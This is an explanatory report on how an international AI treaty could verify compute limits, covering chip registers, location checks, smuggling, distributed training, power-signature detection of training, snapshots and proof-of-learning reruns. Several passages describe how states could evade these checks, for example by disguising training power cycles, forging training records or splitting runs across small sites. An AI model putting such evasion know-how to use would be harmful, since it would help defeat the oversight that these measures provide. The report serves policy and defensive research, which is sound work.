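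The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

Inspectors would count and track AI chips from the manufacture of processors and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The US and China could also agree to cap yearly production so that neither could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

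American rules already make chip factories responsible for some checks. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told them to presume that an advanced processor was subject to the AI controls unless they could show otherwise, for instance because it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry that defines the controlled chips.

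For chips already in use, the draft relies on declarations. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of its large groups of chips, listing the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. Some governments have begun to collect such data for their own purposes. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA.

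Inspectors would then visit the sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology version in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The draft suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move small groups of them to a larger facility and use them remotely. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks. This concession would probably be necessary for an agreement, but it would reduce access at the sites where a rival most suspects cheating.

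A party would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise a party could report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere. Sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be forbidden.

These records allow inspectors to draw up a balance much like the one for plutonium:

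chips unaccounted for = opening stock + new chips + arrivals − departures − certified destruction − closing count

Chips do not stick to the inside of pipes as plutonium does, so the number inspectors count should exactly match the records. Any gap means that somebody has made a mistake in the records or removed chips. Even a small gap matters. Suppose a country's records show a million H100s and inspectors find 980,000. Under the draft's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, the missing 2 per cent could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours.

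Negotiators could define a "significant quantity" of chips, as the IAEA does for plutonium. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, so the quantity would have to be around a hundred chips, or about a dozen servers. To detect that many missing chips in a country with a million, the chip register would need to be accurate to one part in ten thousand.

The draft's timetable suggests how hard this would be. Its articles give parties 120 days to find and register every group above the limit. But an appendix sets a deadline of the first day for groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, day 10 for more than 1,000 and day 100 for more than 100, and allows two years for the rest. Negotiators would have to choose between setting a deadline that parties could not meet and leaving small groups unregistered for a long time.

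### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents because few individuals own that many and because such a group could not easily break the ban on large training runs. On their assumptions it would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. In one year it could perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the result would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft requires prior approval above 10²² FLOP. The largest group that needs no monitoring could therefore perform 20 to 50 times that amount, and could reach the threshold in about a week.

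The limit gives even less protection against changes to existing models. The draft bans such changes above 10²³ FLOP, but an army laboratory with sixteen H100s in two ordinary eight-chip servers could reach that threshold in 73 days without having to declare its equipment. The limit would have to fall to about three chips to make this take a year, and efficiency improvements would let even three chips do more over time.

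The draft also caps the total memory of an unmonitored group at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. For newer chips, this is the tighter restriction. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a site could have only nine of them. The memory cap is meant to make it harder to train a large model by spreading the work over several small sites. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site at the cap could train a model with up to about 80 billion weights without using slower storage.

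### Checking where a chip is

Counting would be cheaper if chips could prove their own location. Many recent AI chips contain a secret key that allows them to identify themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the answer. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways:

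greatest possible distance = 100 kilometres × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network could delay a reply from a nearby chip. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

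Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, but a state could defeat it. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted a chip's key could answer from another machine near the server while the chip was elsewhere. They think existing chips would probably need better protection against tampering, or a secure second processor next to them. Owners can also refuse to install the software or disconnect the chip. Scher and colleagues therefore treat software-based tracking as a supplement, useful mainly against private smugglers.

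Another of the three bills in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of check on exported American AI chips. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June 2026, is looser. It would accept regular audits at the customer's site, statements from a reliable American company that all the chips are accounted for, or timed signals from trusted servers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue the requirement and could keep a record of each chip's location and user. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a remote off switch or a location check that needs hardware changes.

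The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the bill to require ten more officials and to cost $12 million over 2026–2031. Ten officials would be a small staff for tracking hundreds of thousands of chips, so the companies would do most of the work. Nvidia and other chip companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's location software, which can support government audits.

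Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States. China could hardly accept that exemption in a treaty, and it would be unlikely to trust location software written by an American company. Each side would need to examine the software's code, or rely on cameras and visits.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

The opening stock is the least certain figure in the balance, because nobody knows how many AI chips China has. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled there, a range too wide to base a register on. If gathered in suitable data centres, 100,000 H100s would be enough for three of the 100-day runs described at the start of this section, and 1 million would be enough for 34.

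Individual cases support the idea of a large trade but do not narrow the range much. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That would buy about 32,000 H100s at the price given earlier. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

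Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, describes the usual smuggling method. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. The factory's records and the first customs declaration are correct, but the trail ends with a company that no longer exists. Rounds's bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

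Chinese factories also make AI chips, which don't appear in American sales records. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of an H100's processing power, so these figures equal about 160,000 and 470,000 H100s. The estimates cover different years, and neither is an audited count. Kessler also had a reason to choose a low figure, since he was defending the export controls.

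A treaty would give inspectors access to Chinese factories, which could let them count the chips made from then on. For chips already made, they would have to rely on Chinese records, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors had to start from each member's declarations. China would have a similar worry about American chips in classified facilities. Both sides would have to decide how many missing chips they could tolerate. Because a forbidden run would take only about a hundred chips, neither could be confident that the number missing was low enough to be safe.

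### Spreading training across small sites

A party with undeclared chips could avoid large data centres by dividing a run among many small sites. On the draft's assumptions, and if communication caused no delay, eight sites with 16 H100s each could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 92 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would require about 730 such sites.

Slow connections between sites used to make it impractical to split a training run among them. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is 40 gigabytes, which takes over five minutes to send through a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle 97 per cent of the time. But in 2023, DeepMind researchers presented DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites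 combine their results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the idle time in this example falls to 6 per cent.

The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. It connected up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft's threshold for prior approval, but each server had only half the limit of 16 chips.

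The draft would count those servers as one group because its definition includes any chips that work together on a task, wherever they are. It would also count chips as a group if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, and it would restrict research into distributed training. These provisions would make the evasion illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that small sites in different cities were cooperating over links of one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection.

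Spreading a run this way usually makes training less efficient as the number of sites grows. Each site also needs enough memory for its share of the work, and every additional site needs staff who might talk. A government could plausibly hide eight rooms of servers, but hiding 730 would be much harder. Larger sites would reduce the number needed, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Six such groups would have about 30,000 chips, slightly more than the 29,000 needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

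A limit on group size is therefore more effective against the largest training runs than against those just large enough for the draft to ban. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8, which would raise the number of sites needed for a forbidden run from 8 to about 15, but would also bring many more small laboratories and companies into the register. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

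## Measuring power, heat and network traffic

Unregistered AI chips still draw electricity and give off heat, and they also exchange data if they work with chips elsewhere. Inspectors can measure all of this without reading any code. Reinhold and Reuter's list for cyber facilities begins with power, cooling and bandwidth.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 can draw 700 watts. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the building has to remove the heat. If all of this comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would draw:

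29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 40 megawatts

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from public sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a formula for the most power a site can draw, which is higher than its usual consumption:

site capacity = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 accounts for computing equipment other than the AI servers. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total capacity divided by the capacity of its computing equipment. The institute assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so the formula gives a capacity of 51 to 59 megawatts for the 29,000 chips. A counting rule would have to specify whether it limited capacity or consumption, since the two differ here by at least a quarter.

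A draw of 40 megawatts is small by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI estimates 147 megawatts per building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, so the run would fill just over a quarter of one building. Epoch AI (2025) expected several data centres to need a gigawatt each soon, 25 times as much as the run. Heavy industry uses similar amounts. A large electric furnace for melting scrap steel can draw more than 100 megawatts, and an aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year needs about 800. The amount of power a site uses is therefore not enough to identify it as a data centre.

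The amount of computing possible under a fixed power ceiling can grow quickly as AI chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. It forecasts 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. The power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.19 to 0.44 kilowatts, so the same ceiling would allow 2.7 times as much computing after two years.

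### Reading a power meter

A meter on the cables entering a site measures the electricity it draws, and good billing meters are accurate to within half a per cent. Inspectors can install one outside the computer halls, but they need to meter every supply, including on-site generators such as the gas turbines at Abilene. A rival would also want to own and seal the meters, because the local power company may answer to the government under inspection.

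Power readings are most useful for checking a declaration. Suppose a party declares 15,000 H100s at a site that draws 40 megawatts. That is 2.7 kilowatts per chip, while Epoch AI's formula gives only 2 kilowatts at full load, even for less efficient sites. Inspectors would have good reason to look for undeclared equipment. A reading that fits the declaration is less conclusive, since an operator could leave declared chips idle and use the electricity for undeclared ones.

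*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes comparing a site's declared work with the total computation that its power readings imply. Inspectors would need to predict how much power given equipment should draw during a given training run, which the paper lists as an open research problem. If their prediction were off by 20 per cent, a fifth of a large site's work could go unexplained.

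### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company statements, permits and images. It distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show cleared land and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

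The analysts then estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. From this they calculate the power available to the computing equipment:

equipment power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. They could check this against a permit, which listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts:

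144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The cooling capacity should lie between the power of the computing equipment and that of the whole site. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the equipment in this building could therefore draw between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. Where the institute had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. The institute expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its analysts had adjusted the model to fit the comparison figures, so those figures are a weak test of the model. The product specifications would also allow errors of up to a factor of two.

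An error of a factor of 1.4 either way puts the power of the whole Omaha site between about 170 and 330 megawatts. That range spans about 160 megawatts, four times the 40 megawatts needed for the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Satellite images can therefore show roughly how big a site this large is, but they cannot rule out an undeclared run of that size there.

Some errors are much larger. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The institute therefore combines sources where it can. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and judged 147 the most trustworthy.

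Permits are much less likely to be available for a military site or in a secretive country. Analysts from rival states would also need common rules for interpreting satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Without such rules, a satellite estimate is better suited to triggering a visit than to proving a breach. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

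### Looking for an undeclared site

Satellites can also search for undeclared sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that, as dangerous training came to need fewer chips, finding hidden sites would fail before either tracking new chips or monitoring known sites.

Some researchers consider satellite surveillance reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, but say it might fail below that. Such a site would need 290 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The 100 H100s that could break the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ban in 117 days would draw about 140 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket. Satellite searches could therefore help enforce a limit at the frontier, but would be of little use for the draft treaty's much lower limit.

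Public researchers have located only part of the world's AI computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15 per cent of 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to their owners, which does not always reveal where the chips are. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A government could find more, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and has no spies or military satellites.

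The best time to find a large site is during construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years, and satellites can photograph them repeatedly during that time. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined an extreme case, a hidden underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and concluded that it would be technically feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because chips need so much hands-on maintenance during a large run. According to the study, satellites combined with supply-chain checks would probably be good at detecting the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction.

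Nobody can measure how often such searches fail, because undiscovered sites are missing from every count. A simple calculation shows why the construction period matters. Suppose a monthly search has a 10 per cent chance of recognising a site while builders are at work and a 2 per cent chance afterwards. The chance of finding it during 18 months of construction is:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Another year of searching would raise this chance only to about 0.88. The monthly chances are invented, and the formula treats each search as independent. In practice, a disguise that works one month will probably work the next, so the true chance would be lower. Staff and suppliers might still reveal the site, but a smaller site has fewer employees who could talk.

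### Measuring network capacity

Inspectors measure how much data a site can exchange with the outside world by counting its cables and noting the speed of the equipment at each end. They have to be at the site, but the measurement is almost free of error because a 10-gigabit port cannot carry more than 10 gigabits per second. The main risk is that they miss a cable or a wireless link.

Inspectors can measure network traffic with a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light in an optical fibre to a recorder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design that uses such splitters and does not require the two sides to trust the same processor. Its developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

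The amount of traffic between a site and the outside is weak evidence of whether the site is training a model. A large training run inside one building sends most of its data between chips in that building, and a video service with no AI chips may use many external connections. However, limiting external bandwidth can stop separate sites from training a model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text answers but not the updates that training sites have to share.

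A line of 10 megabits per second would carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. A full update to a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights is 140 gigabytes and would take 31 hours to send over the same line. Even if sites training the model together exchanged updates only once every 500 ten-second steps, their chips would be idle about 96 per cent of the time. Slower lines would also make it hard to smuggle a model out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that copying a 70-billion-weight model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

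The draft treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second is far looser. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the drafters wanted a limit above the speed of almost any home or office connection, so that people would never break the rule by accident. But at 25 gigabits per second, the 140-gigabyte update takes only 45 seconds to send, a minor delay if the sites exchange updates about once an hour. Only the draft's rule that cooperating chips count as one group would cover sites training together in this way.

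A limit on network capacity is practical at declared sites because inspectors can remove surplus cables and seal the rest. They would also have to limit the number of chips behind each connection, because 128 H100s in one building could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP without sending any data outside.

### Telling training from inference

The pattern of power use over time may show what chips are doing, though total power does not. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again. This cycle takes about a second, and power falls by around 30 per cent during the exchange. A chip running inference handles requests that arrive and finish at different times, so its power varies less regularly.

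Researchers have tested this idea at three distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chip's own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole site.

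| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of measurement | Inside the chip | Chip's power cables | Site's power supply |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20, with 2 sufficient |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 1,610 recordings of one H200 | Simulated power data |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy across all runs | 97% accuracy without disguise | At least 96% of undisguised training detected |
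| Hardest disguise | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests differed in their data, observation times and false alarms. In each test, disguising the work made detection harder but not impossible.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training, tested the classifier against them and retrained it on the results. In the last round, the attacker could examine the classifier's inner workings and evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on other attacks of this kind, the classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of those it had not seen. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise,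 with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent.

These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a state could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect the readings against tampering. Their classifier mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, checking each of 29,000 chips once while they ran only inference would produce nearly 900 false alarms, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting.

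Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that belongs to the inspector, so the inspector does not have to trust the chip's software. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work for five seconds at a time. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the weights, a step that mostly moves data through memory and draws less power than the calculations before it.

The researchers then tried four disguises, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with decoy inference. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth combined decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The detector caught this one 48–88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule that looked for its brief dip in power.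 But a rule made for a known disguise may not work on the next one. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At one probe per chip, a site with 29,000 chips would need as many probes, and inspectors would probably have to watch over them continuously.

A single meter for the whole site would be much easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the one-second training cycle in simulated power data, even when its speed drifted. They divided each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and measured the strength of 23 possible frequencies in each. Their method, which they borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, finds the path through these frequencies with the highest score:

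score = (total strength along the path − total size of its jumps) ÷ number of pieces

A training cycle produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so its path scores well. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses points. Simpler tests that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady training runs but only 23 per cent of runs whose speed drifted moderately. The new method caught every run in both cases.

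The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter that records a total every 15 or 30 minutes would miss the cycle.

Kimpson's team tried eight ways of disguising the cycle, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method. The more effective version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but combining the results over a day still exposed 87 per cent of runs. In tests with a very small language model, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. If that held for large models, the 100-day run would take 193 days on the same chips, giving inspectors almost twice as long to notice it.

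These results come from a model of a data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues had no real measurements to check their simulation of inference against. They also left out large batteries, which could smooth a site's power demand before it reached the meter. Many operators may install such batteries simply to protect the grid. Inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips, but this would bring them closer to equipment the owner wants to keep private.

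The site meter works best as an alarm that triggers an inspection. Kimpson's team set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent per site, so inspectors watching 1,000 honest sites would expect about one false alarm, provided that real sites behave like the simulated ones. Some honest sites would not, because processing a large batch of documents can produce a regular cycle without any training, and so can the power controls on some chips. The meter would also pick up fine-tuning that a treaty allowed, and inspectors could not reliably work out from its readings how much computation a run had used.

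## Checking what declared computers were used for

A power meter may reveal that a site is training a model, but it cannot show which model or what data went into it. Reinhold suggested retraining the model from the declared data, which is practical for a small military model. If a program that recognises vehicles took a few hours to train on one server, an inspector could repeat the training in an afternoon and test both versions on the same photographs.

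Repeating a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take as much computing as the original, occupying 29,000 H100s for 100 days. It would also leave the inspectorate with a copy of a model that the treaty might prohibit.

### Why honest runs differ

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives three more reasons why a full rerun would not work. Developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights. A cheating developer might invent a false training history that led to the same weights. Even an honest developer could not reproduce a large run exactly.

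The last problem comes from rounding. In a common 16-bit format, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 go up in steps of 2, so the order of addition matters:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

In the first sum, the chip rounds 2,049 down to 2,048 each time. During training, thousands of chips add numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences build up. A different type of chip may also divide the sums differently. An inspector who demanded identical weights would therefore accuse honest developers of cheating.

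### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit proposed recording small traces of every training run and checking a sample of them. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It would also record a digital fingerprint of the copy. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made.

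Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to produce a matching training record with the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved during training). A chip holds millions of weights or more, so an invented record is very unlikely to produce the same values by chance.

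The number of chips to inspect depends on *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot:

*q* = (chips in the run ÷ all the owner's chips) × (1 − e^(−*ft*))

Here *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *t* is the length of the run in days. For a probability *p* of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to check:

*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

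Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If chips work at full speed, as Shavit assumed, the run would need about 3,860 of them. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of these chips would hold at least one snapshot, which makes *q* about 3.7 per cent. Inspectors would have to check 62 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would have to check 627 chips a month.

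Snapshots taken before a training run reaches the limit do not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped the run at that point. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year worldwide. That would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 figure was 20.2 million leading AI chips, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470 if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

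Shavit also acknowledged gaps in the plan. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. In the example above, inspectors might not catch a run until 30 days after it finished, by which time somebody could have copied the weights. They could catch large runs before they finished by looking for smaller ones, but they would have to check more chips.

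### Rerunning a random sample

A training record still needs checking, and Shavit adapted a method called proof-of-learning for this. Hengrui Jia and colleagues had devised it in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a disputed model. The inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint on the declared data, and compares the result with the declared weights:

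distance between declared and recomputed weights < ε

The tolerance, ε, allows for rounding. It can be small when segments are short, because the two versions have less time to diverge. A large tolerance would let a cheat alter the record undetected. Baker and colleagues report that random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating in some 2023 training experiments, though few researchers have tested this.

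If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors rerun *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of the segments false and 300 reruns, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of segments falsified | 100 reruns | 300 reruns | 3,000 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

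The size of the record hardly affects these percentages, so sampling is attractive for large runs. If a developer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 100,000 equal segments, 300 reruns would take 0.3 per cent of the original computation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s could complete the reruns in about nine days.

The calculation assumes that the developer hands over fingerprints of the whole record before the inspectors choose segments, because otherwise the developer could repair the chosen ones. The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun exposed one only half the time, the chance of detection in the main example would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

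Above all, the record has to be complete. If a site performed 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer left 1 per cent of that out of the record, every rerun of the recorded work would still match, but the missing 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit. Reruns can show that the declared work is genuine, but inspectors need other evidence that the site did nothing else.

### Forged records

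A cheater could join the first half of one genuine training run to the second half of another. Only the segment at the join would be false, and inspectors who reran 300 of 100,000 segments would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore need a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

Someone could also choose the starting weights or the order of the data so that a false training history led to the right result. To prevent this, the parties could require developers to set both by an agreed random process. Inspectors could also check whether the model predicted its most recent training data more accurately than older data, a pattern Dami Choi and colleagues found in real models in 2023.

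Reinforcement learning makes these checks harder, because the model generates data during training, and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer generated the data in a way that would not help with a forgery.

A fraudulent training program could appear to learn while copying finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could require developers to divide the code into standard parts, including one that calculates the adjustments to the weights and another that applies them. They could then run each part separately and replace the developer's calculation with their own.

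None of these defences has been proven to stop every forgery. Later researchers found ways to fool the original version of proof-of-learning, and Baker and colleagues expect new attacks. Inspectors do have one advantage, because a developer has to submit the record without knowing all the tests they will run on it. Shavit compared this to the IAEA's practice of keeping some of its methods secret.

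### Six layers of verification

In 2025 Baker and colleagues set out a wider system, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would need to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The declared computers did no other large-scale work.
- There were no large undeclared groups of AI chips.

A rerun addresses only the first. The paper describes six "layers", each a set of methods that could in principle establish all four. A party that wanted to cheat would look for the violation least likely to be detected, so a layer with a 95 per cent chance of detecting three kinds of violation and a 30 per cent chance for the fourth offers little more than 30 per cent protection.

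The table summarises the layers. Its columns on trust and secrets are partly inferences from the paper's descriptions.

| Layer | What inspectors use | Whom they must trust | Secrets exposed | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the chip's work | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Few, unless the protection fails | Unsolved security problems |
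| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Makers of the taps and the analysis computers | Potentially all the data the taps record | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings, with sample reruns | Makers of the sensors and operators of the rerun computers | Model and data, if the rerun computers leak | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Employees who know about a violation | What employees choose to reveal | Usable at short notice |
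| Interviews | Answers from staff | Nobody fully, since employees may lie | What employees let slip | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | The government that collects it | No agreed limit | Already in use |

**Security features in chips.** In the first layer, a chip would run only approved system software and sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced the result. It would keep a count of its certificates in storage that the owner could not alter, so inspectors would notice if one was missing. This layer would give the most direct view of a chip's work. By 2023, developers had released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software.

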